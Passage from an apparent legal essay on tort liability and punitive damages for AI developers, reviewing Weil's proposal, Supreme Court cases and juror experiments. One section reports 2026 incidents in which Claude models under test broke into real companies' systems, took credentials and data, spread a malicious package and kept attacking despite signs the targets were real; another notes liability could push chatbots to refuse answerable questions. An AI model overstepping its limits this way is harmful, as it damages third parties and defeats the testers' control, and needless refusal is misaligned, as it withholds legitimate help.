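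Wrongful-death suits are better evidence because they are common. When a careless driver kills a pedestrian, the pedestrian's widow can sue for her own losses, and in most states the money goes directly to her instead of through the estate, where creditors could reach it. Zipursky objects that these claims needed statutes, but Ramakrishnan answers that several American courts let husbands and fathers recover before any statute required it. He also points out that under New York's 1847 statute, juries were to award what they deemed "fair and just", a phrase people use about what someone is owed, not about incentives. The defendant need not have foreseen that the victim had a family. If a drug dealer carelessly injures a colleague who is really an undercover police officer, he owes her relatives compensation even if he had every reason to think she had none.

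If Ramakrishnan is right about these cases, opponents of Weil's plan can no longer argue that a plaintiff may recover only for a wrong to herself. Strict liability would also no longer be an anomaly in tort law, because his theory accepts that someone who has done nothing wrong can be responsible for an injury. If a company negligently deploys a model to watch for shoplifters and innocent customers are locked in a back room as a result, he sees nothing in the nature of tort law that should stop courts from compensating them, although false imprisonment traditionally requires an intention to confine. His theory might also help people whom a recklessly released system injures in a way nobody predicted, since greater culpability would make up for less foreseeability.

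However, the theory does not justify the $20 million, because it still requires the plaintiff to have suffered damage through the infringement of a right. If someone carelessly kills a rare wild animal that a zookeeper hoped to capture, the zookeeper loses money but cannot recover it, because she never owned the animal. The billions of people whom the developer endangered have not even suffered a loss, so they could not sue under Ramakrishnan's theory, and nothing in it lets the trial participant collect for them.

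Ramakrishnan's brief remarks on punitive damages give Weil's proposal a little more support. If the woman behind the bushes had been a foreseeable but very unlikely victim, Ramakrishnan thinks a jury could properly award her estate punitive damages, even though the gunman was hardly careless towards her. The award would reflect his overall culpability, which includes trying to murder someone else. By the same reasoning, a jury might punish a developer that injured one person while recklessly endangering everybody. But this reasoning applies only to culpable developers, and Weil would make even a developer that was not culpable pay punitive damages.

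### When the stakes are gigantic

In his article on AI, Ramakrishnan mostly leaves justice between the parties aside, partly because, he suggests, gigantic risks may "swamp" it. He adds that ordinary morality is too divided over fault and strict liability to clearly favor either, and that even someone with a theory based wholly on rights can object to liability rules that hurt outsiders.

The claim about swamping assumes that justice between two people can be outweighed, which most people accept in everyday life. A man who has promised to drive his friend to the airport should break the promise if he finds a neighbour having a heart attack and nobody else can take her to hospital. If an ambulance is already at her door, he should keep the promise. Her life is worth as much in both cases, but in the second, saving it does not require breaking the promise.

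The same goes for AI. In Weil's example, the release of a system carries 8,100 expected deaths. If the prospect of punitive damages reduced that figure by a tenth, it would save 810 lives on average, and a developer's complaint that it had to pay one plaintiff too much would look trivial. But if a licensing scheme would save the same 810 people without an unfair award, the punitive damages would save no additional lives, and the complaint would stand. Whether public safety outweighs justice between the parties therefore depends on how many more lives tort law would save than the best available alternative, and a large risk does not guarantee that this number is large.

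The claim therefore overrides the objection when no regulator is acting. But if a government is able and willing to regulate as effectively as tort law would, accepting the claim means conceding the objection. There is then no reason to use tort law, because the considerations that make a lawsuit an appropriate response to an injury are the ones supposedly outweighed. Ramakrishnan seems to have the first situation in mind, since he expects tort law to be the main form of governance only until stronger regulation arrives, and he thinks such regulation is urgent.

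The claim that large enough stakes outweigh justice between litigants could also hurt victims. Ramakrishnan warns that the fear of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers that the public relies on them to find. Suppose a legislature became convinced that it could prevent a catastrophe by granting immunity from suit to any developer that revealed everything it knew. The reasoning that could justify giving the trial participant $20 million could then also justify taking away her $100,000. Someone troubled by taking away the $100,000 has some reason to hesitate over awarding the $20 million.

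One can accept his point about outsiders without giving up on justice. Strict liability might lead a developer to withhold a model that finds security flaws in software. If criminals then exploit a flaw the model would have caught, a hospital's computers could fail, and a patient who had no part in any lawsuit between the developer and its users could die. A theorist who thinks that the only positive aim of tort law is justice between the parties can still object to the rule that left her unprotected, on the ground that this aim should not be pursued at an outsider's expense.

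This argument supports restraining liability better than it supports expanding it. Weil could reply that too little liability also leaves outsiders unprotected, and that a rights theorist who counts the hospital patient cannot ignore people who would die in a catastrophe. But the theorist can say that these people's claim is against the state, which has many ways to protect them. It does not follow that one injured plaintiff should receive damages on their account.

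### Harm that money cannot repair

In *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution* (2003), Gregory Keating of the University of Southern California argues that people who impose significant risks of death or devastating injury should take more care than a cost-benefit test requires. Such a test can weigh small savings for a great many people against the deaths of a few. Keating instead compares what each person stands to lose, without adding up losses across people. Someone who dies loses everything, and no payment can restore it, whereas a customer who pays slightly more for a product loses very little. He concludes that those who impose such risks should reduce them as far as they can without making the activity unworkable.

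American law already applies a standard like this in some workplaces. A 1970 statute requires the government to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible", and in 1981 the Supreme Court held that regulators limiting cotton dust, which causes a serious lung disease, did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. Suppose an AI developer's system has a 4% chance of killing ten people, and another round of testing would cost $5 million and lower the chance to 3%. The testing would save a tenth of a life on average, or one life for every $50 million. A cost-benefit test that valued a life at $10 million would not require the testing, but Keating's standard would require it if the developer could afford it and stay in business.

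The standard applies only to significant risks, and it is unclear whether a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is significant for any one person. In a 1980 case about benzene, four justices thought a one-in-a-thousand risk of death might well be significant and a one-in-a-billion risk plainly was not. One in a million falls between the two. If the chance of extinction were one in a hundred, Keating's argument would be very strong. At one in a million, comparing people one at a time has the same problem as Ripstein's theory. Each person's risk is the same whether 8,000 people are sure to die or there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone will, so the comparison cannot explain why many people find the second prospect worse.

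In *Compensation as a Tort Norm* (2014), Mark Geistfeld of New York University argues that a right to compensation can require precautions before an injury, not just payment afterward. He starts from the idea that one person's interest in physical security takes priority over another's interest in doing something risky. A contractor whose blasting cracks a window can respect that priority by paying for the glass, but if the blasting kills someone, he cannot compensate her because she cannot receive the money. In such cases, the only way to respect the victim's right is to prevent the injury, so the duty to take care becomes more important than the duty to pay.

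This helps to explain a feature of existing law that looks perverse on a pure deterrence view. When a careless driver kills someone who has no dependants, the damages may be quite small because they usually exclude the loss of life itself. But the driver may not take less care for that reason. In *The Principle of Misalignment* (2011), Geistfeld examines this gap between the duty and the damages. Likewise, an AI developer could not defend skipping a safety test on the ground that the people its system might kill would leave no one able to sue.

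Geistfeld's argument is about death, but it also applies to a developer too poor to pay for the harm it risks. A victim who cannot collect damages goes uncompensated, as does one who has died, so the developer has the same reason to put prevention first. The demand for extra care can therefore rest on the victim's own right, without the swamping argument. This does not supply the missing incentive, because a bankrupt company still pays only what it has. The argument might support punitive damages against a developer that deliberately took too little care because it knew it would never have to pay in full. A developer that took every precaution it owed and still caused harm would have respected the victim's right, so the argument gives no reason to charge it more than the victim lost.

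## Punitive damages measured by harm that never happened

Theories that treat tort law as justice between the parties leave little room for making an AI developer pay for a disaster it only risked. But American courts do not follow any one theory, and the US Supreme Court accepts deterrence as a proper aim of punitive damages. In 1993 it upheld a punitive award more than 500 times the plaintiff's loss, partly because of harm the defendant had tried but failed to cause. Whether Gabriel Weil's plan would distort tort law therefore depends on how far it goes beyond what courts already allow.

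### Fault, injury and the size of awards

Weil would drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Suppose a hospital's dosing software poisons a patient. Under current law, a jury may award punitive damages if the maker knew about the fault and sold the software anyway. If the maker tested carefully and missed the fault, the patient can recover no more than her loss. Weil would allow punitive damages in both cases if the failure pointed to a catastrophic risk. Weil defends this as a deterrent. But the Supreme Court has regularly said that punitive damages are meant to punish as well as deter, and punishment is not justified when a company did nothing wrong.

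The Constitution may protect such a company. In 1915, the Supreme Court set aside $6,300 in penalties against a telephone company for enforcing a rule about unpaid bills, because the company had acted in good faith and without recklessness. A developer that took every reasonable precaution could make a similar argument. The comparison is not exact. The Court stressed that a telephone company has to serve the public and needs a way to collect its bills, whereas nobody requires a developer to release a model.

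The award would also have little connection to the plaintiff's injury. Courts now ask whether punitive damages bear a reasonable relation to the harm the defendant did to her, or could have done. Under Weil's formula, the danger to everyone else would determine the total. The trial participant's $20 million in punitive damages is 200 times her loss, and the single plaintiff's $81 billion is 8,100 times hers. Weil acknowledges that judges resist high multiples but adds that some precedents support them.

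### Four awards before the Supreme Court

The precedent most helpful to Weil is the US Supreme Court's decision in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). Alliance controlled the rights to oil and gas under a tract of land in West Virginia, and TXO, a much larger company, had agreed to develop them and pay Alliance 22% of the revenue. TXO then wanted to pay less. It bought a worthless deed to the land for $6,000, tried to persuade a man to sign a false affidavit, and sued over the ownership of rights it knew Alliance had. Alliance spent $19,000 defending itself. The jury awarded Alliance that sum and $10 million in punitive damages.

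Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion upholding the award, thought the comparison with $19,000 was misleading. If the scheme had worked, Alliance would have lost royalties that its lawyers put at between $5 million and $8.3 million. Even if the loss were only $1 million, Stevens reasoned, the award would be ten times the potential harm, compared with 526 times the actual harm. He also quoted an example from West Virginia's highest court, in which a man fires a gun wildly into a crowd and, by chance, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could give the owner $10 in compensation and thousands of dollars in punitive damages.

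This gunman is the closest thing in the Supreme Court's cases to a developer that has had a near miss. He did trivial damage but endangered a crowd, and the owner of the glasses collects extra money because of what might have happened. But he was reckless, and a few thousand dollars does not approach the value of the lives he put at risk. If he had a 10% chance of killing one person, Weil's method, which values a life at $10 million, would produce an award of $1 million. The opinion is also weak precedent because only two other justices joined the part about potential harm. Justice Anthony Kennedy did not think comparing the sums was the right test, and voted to uphold the award because he thought the jury had been reacting to TXO's deliberate wrongdoing.

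Three years later, in *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court, with Stevens in the majority, held that a punitive award was grossly excessive. BMW had sold a man a repainted car as new. A jury gave him $4,000 for his loss and $4 million in punitive damages, and Alabama's highest court cut the punitive damages to $2 million, which the US Supreme Court still found too high. It told lower courts to consider how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, how the award compares with the plaintiff's actual and potential harm, and how it compares with the civil or criminal penalties for similar conduct. These guideposts rest on fair notice, the principle that a defendant should be able to know beforehand what conduct will bring punishment and how severe the punishment may be.

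In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer refused to settle a claim against one of its policyholders, exposing him to a judgment larger than his coverage. He and his wife won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. According to the excerpt in Oregon State University's *Substantive Due Process*, the majority thought the case was "neither close nor difficult" and overturned the punitive award. It said few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. It set no rigid limit, and said a higher multiple might be acceptable when an especially bad act caused only a small financial loss. When compensatory damages are substantial, however, an equal amount in punitive damages may be the most a jury can award.

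In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the suit. Jesse Williams, a heavy smoker, had died of a smoking-related illness, and an Oregon jury found that Philip Morris had knowingly led him to believe that cigarettes were safe. His widow's lawyer asked the jurors to think about how many other Jesse Williamses there had been in Oregon over the previous 40 years. They awarded $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court reasoned that Philip Morris had no opportunity to show, for example, that some of those smokers knew the danger, and that the jury could only guess how many victims there were. It sent the case back without deciding whether the award was too large. As Zipursky recounts, Oregon's highest court upheld the verdict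 again, this time on a point of state law, and in 2009 the US Supreme Court let it stand.

| Award | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Multiple | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TXO* | $19,000 | $10 million | 526 | Upheld |
| *Gore* | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 | Overturned |
| *State Farm* | $1 million | $145 million | 145 | Overturned |
| *Williams* | $821,000 | $79.5 million | 97 | Sent back, but eventually stood |
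| Weil's trial participant | $100,000 | $20 million | 200 | Hypothetical |
| Weil's single plaintiff | $10 million | $81 billion | 8,100 | Hypothetical |

### A catastrophe as potential harm

The single plaintiff could argue that human extinction was a potential harm to her, since she would have died with everyone else. *TXO* gives her some support, because Stevens compared the award with what Alliance would have lost if the scheme had succeeded and did not discount that sum for the chance of failure. A court that followed this approach would add $10 million for her life to the $10 million she actually lost. Nine times the total is $180 million, and the $81 billion award is 450 times that. If the court instead multiplied the value of her life by the one-in-a-million chance of extinction, it would add $10.

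The argument works much better for the trial participant, who lost only $100,000. Once a court adds $10 million for her life, her $20 million award is about twice her actual and potential harm, a ratio that looks modest beside the one in *TXO*. This reasoning seems too permissive, because if every catastrophic risk counted as a potential harm to every plaintiff, someone whom an AI system had cheated out of $50 could also claim that $20 million was a reasonable multiple. Courts have reasons to resist this. TXO meant to deprive Alliance of its royalties, whereas the developer did not intend a catastrophe. An earlier decision that Stevens relied on also refers to harm "likely to result" from the defendant's conduct, and the jury in Weil's example put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2%.

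Even an award at a low multiple would be invalid if the jury reached it improperly. In *Williams*, the majority said that potential harm means harm to the plaintiff. A jury applying Weil's proposal would have to start with the expected deaths of thousands of other people, much as the widow's lawyer started with other smokers.

Weil can reasonably reply that the rule forbids punishing a company for injuries it inflicted on strangers, and the catastrophe in a near-miss case has injured nobody. Some of the Court's reasons are also weaker in such a case. A cigarette company may be able to show that a particular smoker knew the danger, but a developer has no similar defence against the eight billion people who would die in an extinction. Because other smokers can bring their own suits, one jury's punishment may duplicate another's, but nobody could sue after an extinction. The Court's objection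 to guesswork is stronger, however, because the Oregon jurors would at least have been estimating deaths that had happened.

The majority did accept that conduct endangering many people is usually more reprehensible than conduct endangering a few, and that juries may take this into account. Stevens, now in dissent, could not see how this differed from punishing the defendant for harm to strangers. Zipursky thinks whether the two differ depends on which wrong the jury is judging. Suppose testers had warned the developer that its system would deceive anyone who stood in its way. The danger to other people would then be evidence of how little the developer cared about people like the trial participant, and could justify a larger award for the wrong it did to her. Weil's formula instead calculates the expected cost of the danger and gives her a share of the proceeds, without treating the danger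 as evidence of anything.

The other tests also count against the $81 billion award. In *Gore*, the Court limited Alabama to punishing conduct within the state and protecting its own consumers. California has about 39 million people, or roughly 0.5% of the world's population. If a Californian jury could count only the danger to Californians, the award would shrink to about $395 million, still about 40 times the plaintiff's loss. On reprehensibility, courts ask whether the defendant disregarded other people's safety, and whether the harm came from malice or deceit rather than accident. A developer that had ignored its testers would do badly on this test, but one that was strictly liable despite taking care would do very well. No existing American penalty for releasing a risky AI model comes close to $81 billion.

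Four justices dissented in *Williams*, and Stevens described punitive damages as a sanction for the public harm that a defendant's conduct "has caused or threatened". One more vote for that view would have brought the law much closer to Weil's plan, so it is hard to argue that measuring a penalty by danger to the public is wholly foreign to American tort law. But Stevens was defending an award against a company that had deliberately deceived its customers. Nothing in his dissent supports penalizing a company that took proper care, which is where Weil's plan departs furthest from existing law.

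### The Claude incidents of 2026

Real near misses are harder to assess than Weil's clinical trial. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, a model had to find secret information on another machine. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. One model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose name matched that of its fictional target, and took passwords and several hundred rows of data. Another, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to get further into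 its network. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped after identifying the target as real. In September, Anthropic published a more critical account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and reported a fourth incident from January.

Suppose one of these companies spent $500,000 investigating the intrusion and replacing its passwords. It would have some good evidence for a negligence suit, because Anthropic lists precautions that it or Irregular, the firm that built the tests, could have taken, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs as the tests ran. A greater obstacle is that copying data does no physical damage, and courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial loss, as in the example of the shopkeepers on the island with the broken bridge. Anthropic might also argue that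 the company was partly to blame, because Claude got in by exploiting weak passwords and systems that required no password. If the company overcame these objections, it could recover up to $500,000.

A plaintiff would probably not win punitive damages. Anthropic's September assessment does find "recklessness", but it uses the word for the models' willingness to do harmful things to finish a task. The law does not treat a model as a person, so the plaintiff would have to show that Anthropic itself was reckless. Comparing Claude to an employee would not get around this. In California, an employer owes punitive damages for an employee's misconduct only if a senior manager authorised or approved it, or knowingly disregarded the danger of employing that person. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection, which suggests carelessness at most. The plaintiff's best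 evidence would be that Anthropic had already reported milder versions of the same behaviour, yet told models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards to attack a target and did not make sure the test was sealed.

Under Weil's rule, the plaintiff would not need this evidence, but a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose the intrusions caused $2 million of compensable harm, a quarter of it to this company. If the tests had carried a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected cost would be $1 million, and the company would receive a quarter of that, or another $250,000. If the chance was one in 10,000, it would receive another $25 million. The first award is half the company's loss and the second is 50 times its loss, and nothing Claude did to the company would help a jury choose between them.

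Both sides could draw on the same document. The plaintiff could point out that when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, the model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. It tended to carry on even when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The defendant could reply that each model was working alone on the exercise it had been given, that none tried to hide what it had done, and that safeguards on a released model would have blocked the three main intrusions. The result would also depend on which decision the plaintiff challenged. If the plaintiff challenged the decision to run the test without sealing it, the jury would consider what the model might have done from there. The estimate could be far larger if the plaintiff challenged the decision to train the model, because the jury would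 then have to consider everything the model might do afterwards.

We know about these incidents because Anthropic looked for them. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and later searched about 481 million transcripts. The two affected organisations it had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions. A developer that might owe an unpredictable share of a trillion-dollar risk would have a strong reason not to search, which is the danger Ramakrishnan sees in liability generally. A legislature could reduce the award for companies that report their own near misses. But if many near misses become known only through such reports, the reduction would also weaken the incentive Weil wants to create.

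### Whether jurors would follow the formula

Weil responded to doubts about juries by telling AXRP that they need only be "noisily coming up with a number that tracks the risk", without a bias in one direction. Experiments on punitive damages give some reason to doubt that juries' numbers would track the risk.

Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman reported two studies in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (2000). In the first, people set punitive damages in personal-injury cases that were identical except for the probability that the wrongdoer would get caught. The economists' multiplier calls for higher awards when that probability is lower, but the awards showed no such pattern. In the second, majorities rejected policies of raising penalties when wrongdoers were hard to catch and lowering them when they were easy to catch. This question required no arithmetic, so poor arithmetic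 alone cannot explain the rejection.

In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, Viscusi (2001) tested whether people eligible for jury service could apply the multiplier when given Polinsky and Shavell's model instructions. Participants often failed to follow the formula. This matters for Weil because his calculation is harder than Polinsky and Shavell's, which takes one probability and one division. His jurors would need the probability and cost of several kinds of catastrophe, the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected, and two elasticities.

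If jurors ignore probabilities, their errors may cancel out on average but still distort developers' incentives. Suppose the formula calls for $81 billion in one case and $9 billion in another where extinction was ten times less likely, but juries award $45 billion in both. If the two kinds of developer are equally common, the average award is exactly right. But a developer that makes extinction ten times less likely would pay no less in damages. The threat of such awards would still discourage companies from releasing advanced systems at all, but it would not reward them for making those systems safer.

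Deliberation does not seem to fix the problem. In *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), the same three researchers reported an experiment with more than 500 mock juries. After deliberating, juries generally chose higher punitive awards than their median member had chosen alone. This is a bias in one direction, which Weil's condition rules out. Courts could correct for the bias if they knew its size in AI cases, but nobody does.

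These experiments are more than twenty years old, and they varied the chance of getting caught, not the chance of a catastrophe. Jurors who see no reason to punish a company more because it nearly escaped detection might still punish it more for endangering more people. Expert witnesses would also explain the risk in far more detail than a short written scenario can. Nobody seems to have tested Weil's formula on mock jurors, though doing so would cost little compared with the sums at stake.

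*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how jurors assign fault for AI injuries. The researchers asked 199 American adults to judge two scenarios each, from a set that included a faked kidnapping and a loss of data. About 36% of them put some of the blame on the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked the participants to divide the blame again. In 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on the method of calculation, participants moved some of the system's blame to the victim or the user. A company that Claude had hacked through a weak password might therefore lose part of its compensation.

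Another result from the same experiment is more favorable to Weil. The participants next learned about legal rules under which a small change in the percentage of fault could greatly change who paid, and a calculator showed them the financial consequences. They rarely changed their answers enough to cross the threshold. This suggests that jurors can often decide a question of fact without letting the financial consequences sway them. However, the participants were dividing blame for an accident that had happened, which is easier than estimating the chance of a hypothetical one.

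Weil also argues that a jury is better placed than a regulator to judge the risk, because by the time of the trial a particular system has failed, and the failure is evidence of how dangerous it was. His formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* limits this advantage because it excludes hindsight. Jurors would have to hear for several days how a system had deceived and injured people, and then estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it beforehand. The failure may still help them decide what the developer ought to have noticed, but using it only for that purpose is harder than Weil's reply suggests.

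### A statute and a public fund

A statute could remove several of these difficulties. It could abolish the malice requirement, which California judges cannot do. It could also set out a schedule of charges, which would give developers fair notice and supply the comparable penalties that courts look for under *Gore*. The rule about single-digit multiples might also be flexible. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, a chapter on the case, Catherine Sharkey argues that the Supreme Court meant its ratios as guidelines, which should not override a state's legitimate purposes. She complains that few courts ask why a state awards punitive damages before they calculate the ratio. A statute could state that purpose explicitly. If Congress passed it, one state's jury could not impose that state's policy on the others.

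But a statute directing juries to punish a developer for the danger to strangers would still be open to constitutional challenge under *Williams*.

Weil would also send part of the money to a fund for AI safety. Under Oregon's 30% rule, the single plaintiff would keep $24.3 billion of her $81 billion. A legislature could give her a much smaller share, since she needs only enough to make the suit worthwhile. But most cases settle. If she expects to keep $24.3 billion after a trial, she should accept a settlement of $30 billion, and the developer should be willing to pay it. The fund would then get nothing, and the developer would save $51 billion. With a smaller share, she would accept even less. The state would therefore need the power to veto settlements, which would effectively make it a party to the suit.

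Sharing the money with the public also weakens the claim that the award is private redress. Zipursky suggests that when a state puts punitive damages into its own revenue, courts could reasonably treat all such awards there as partly public sanctions, which require stricter safeguards. Stevens went further in his *Williams* dissent, where he counted Oregon's share of the $79.5 million as another reason to treat the award like a criminal penalty. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on excessive fines does not cover awards that go entirely to a private plaintiff. A developer ordered to pay $81 billion, mostly to a public fund, would have a good argument that the ban protects it.

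A legislature might do better to call the payment a penalty from the start. In 1919, the Supreme Court upheld a $75 penalty that a railway had to pay a passenger for overcharging her 66 cents, even though the penalty was more than 100 times her loss. It reasoned that a legislature punishing the breach of a public law may base the amount on the wrong to the public, even if the money goes to the person harmed by the breach. This reasoning is the most promising legal basis for something like Weil's award. The trial participant would recover her $100,000 in tort, and the same court could order the developer to pay a statutory penalty for endangering everyone else.

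Neither Weinrib nor Zipursky would recognise the second payment as tort law, even though the participant brought the suit and received some of the money. Weil might not mind, since he cares about what developers expect to pay, not what lawyers call it. But the change would have a drawback for him, because a strictly liable developer may have broken no rule, whereas the railway had broken a law about fares. A legislature that wanted to impose such a penalty would first have to decide what developers must do, such as which tests they must run before releasing a model.

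## Strict liability, misuse by others and the cost of stretching tort law

No court has awarded anything quite like Weil's punitive damages, but the other liability rules proposed for AI look more familiar. For more than 150 years, judges have made some defendants pay for harm they caused despite being careful, and they occasionally hold one person liable for another's crime. Someone who rejects Weil's punitive damages might still accept strict liability for developers, or liability for attacks that their models make possible. Whether these rules also distort tort law depends on how far they depart from precedent, and why.

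### Paying without fault

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water broke through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made the mill owner pay even though he had not been careless. American courts later applied strict liability to blasting. In 1972, Washington State's highest court extended it to hauling petrol by road, partly because an explosion tends to destroy the evidence of what caused it.

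Under the latest Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common usage. Supporters of strict liability for AI focus on the first condition. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting, in which debris may land somewhere unexpected even if the crew is careful. The comparison is reasonable for whatever risk remains after careful testing.

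The second condition is a bigger obstacle. Ramakrishnan expects that models with dangerous capabilities will soon be common, which would make it hard for courts to call their development abnormally dangerous. The Restatement's commentary counts electric wires and gas mains as in common usage even where one company runs them all, because they reach most homes. That weakens a reply Weil could make, that only a handful of companies build the most capable systems. Ramakrishnan also notes that courts generally impose strict liability on people who use a dangerous thing, not on people who sell it. A quarry is strictly liable for damage from the dynamite it sets off, but the company that sold it the dynamite usually is not. A developer whose customers use its model looks more like the dynamite company.

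Strict liability is also awkward for anyone who thinks a tort is a wrong. One could say that a careful blaster who injures someone breaches a duty not to injure people by blasting, but that doesn't explain why a careful driver has no similar duty. Goldberg and Zipursky treat strict liability as a possible exception to their theory, while Ramakrishnan's theory can include it because it allows claims against people who did nothing wrong. Two other writers have tried to find a wrong, or something close to one, in the decision to let a machine act.

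### Machines that act for people

Autonomous machines make the problem harder because they can learn to behave in ways their designers did not foresee. Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, explains why this seems to leave victims without a claim. If a delivery robot learns a dangerous shortcut and knocks someone down, the victim has suffered harm, but perhaps no designer, manufacturer or owner did anything wrongful that led to it.

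Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes the risk. Huberman compares two British cases from the 1960s. In the first, workers left a manhole open with lamps beside it, and a lamp fell in and caused an explosion that burned a child. The defendants had to pay because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. In the second, a cover fell into a cauldron of molten liquid, which erupted and burned a worker. His employer did not have to pay, because it could have foreseen a splash but not an eruption. If a robot hit someone while taking a shortcut, a court following the second case would ask whether its designer could have foreseen that particular shortcut, while a court following the first would ask only whether the designer could have foreseen that the robot might hit someone.

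Huberman suggests that strict liability goes further in the same direction. The court describes the risk so broadly that the activity itself counts as tortious, because it exposes people to much more danger than they accept in ordinary life. The plaintiff must still show that she suffered the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. A neighbour hit by flying rock can recover damages from the blaster, but one who trips over his parked van must prove negligence. On this account, strict liability keeps the link between the person who did the harm and the person who suffered it. However, it applies only to exceptional risks, so it would more easily cover an AI system that might attack a power grid than one that recommends films.

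Tilley (2022), in *Just Strict Liability*, identifies a different wrong, the failure to give other people the human care they deserve. People avoid hurting each other by noticing who is nearby, guessing what they will do and adjusting. Dynamite can do none of these things, so Tilley thinks someone who lights a fuse fails to give others that care, even if the blast is efficient and unlikely to hurt anyone. If the blast does hurt someone, she argues, justice requires him to compensate them. For the same reason, she proposes negligence liability when AI assists a person who stays in control, as in a car that helps its driver to brake, and strict liability when AI replaces the person, as in a driverless car.

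This would make strict liability part of justice instead of an exception to it, but the theory covers too many cases. If automatic doors replace a lift attendant who would have noticed a trapped coat, the theory implies that the building's owner wrongs everyone who rides in the lift, and few people would accept that. The comparison with dynamite is also weaker than it was in 2022, because current AI systems can interpret a situation and change course, although Anthropic's models sometimes kept attacking computers after seeing signs that the computers were real. Tilley could answer that a machine's caution is no substitute for a person's, but people whom a machine's caution has protected, such as a pedestrian avoided by a driverless car, may disagree.

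Tilley's theory also tends to pick out a different defendant from Weil's. In Weil's clinical trial, the organisation running the trial replaced human recruiters with an AI system, so it handed over the job of dealing with participants, while the developer only supplied the system. The developer would be the obvious defendant if it ran the system itself, as Anthropic did in its cybersecurity tests. In either case, the theory supports compensation for the people the system injured, which is much less than Weil wants.

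### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan opposes a general rule of strict liability because a strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a developer could earn $10 million by releasing a model that finds security flaws. Businesses and hospitals would gain another $100 million that they never pay the developer, and criminals would use the model to do $30 million of harm. Society would be $80 million better off with the release. But under strict liability the developer would lose $20 million by releasing the model, so it would keep the model to itself. Under a negligence rule, a jury could find the release reasonable, in which case the developer would keep its $10 million.

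The rule would also affect what a model tells people. A chatbot that helps doctors with diagnosis may suggest a plausible illness that turns out to be wrong. If the developer must pay whenever a patient dies after such a mistake, it has a reason to make the chatbot refuse difficult questions, including many it would have answered correctly. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably already driven some useful vaccines off the market or reduced their production.

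Weil, like Shavell, proposes keeping strict liability and subsidising the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general grant would make the developer richer without changing its decision about any particular answer. If answering a question about safe doses of a medicine earns nothing extra and risks a lawsuit, the developer will still prefer not to answer. A subsidy would have to reward specific capabilities in specific circumstances, and running it would take a great deal of expertise.

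Another compromise is to limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan sees no principled place to draw the line between a model that can attack a power grid by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code and one that can find flaws in simple code. These models differ in how much risk they create, which a negligence case would examine anyway. But the law draws rough lines elsewhere, such as between blasting and demolition with a hammer. A legislature could name a few capabilities and leave the rest to negligence, though it might have to revise the list often.

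Ramakrishnan also disputes one of Weil's main reasons for wanting strict liability, that negligence law cannot reach the decision to release a model when no known precaution would make it safe. In 1951, the House of Lords rejected the claim of a woman hit by a ball from a cricket ground, because the chance of such an accident was tiny. But Lord Reid said that if a club could not play there without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could likewise find it negligent to release an AI system that nobody knows how to control. This reduces but does not remove the need for strict liability, since a plaintiff would still have to prove that the risk was unreasonable when the developer released the system.

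These arguments rest on consequences, so a believer in corrective justice cannot simply borrow them. The benefits to hospitals and businesses do not concern the particular plaintiff or defendant, so Weinrib would exclude them from a judge's reasoning just as he excludes deterrence. A good enough subsidy would also remove this objection, but it would not remove one based on the absence of a wrong.

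Ramakrishnan thinks courts should also change negligence law. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that swindles a customer, the customer may have no claim under existing law, because negligence seldom covers purely financial loss and the software is not a person who can commit fraud. He would impose a duty to take care not to release systems that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. He would also let a jury infer the developer's carelessness from an obvious malfunction alone, such as a chatbot urging a child to kill himself.

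### When someone else does the harm

Suppose a criminal uses a model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The criminal may be abroad or penniless, so the patient's family would rather sue the developer. The latest Restatement appears to help them. In *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) read it to mean that anyone who carelessly increases the risk that another person will wrongfully injure somebody is liable for the injury, and that a jury then divides the damages between the two wrongdoers. They call this rule liability for negligent enabling and argue that it misdescribes the law.

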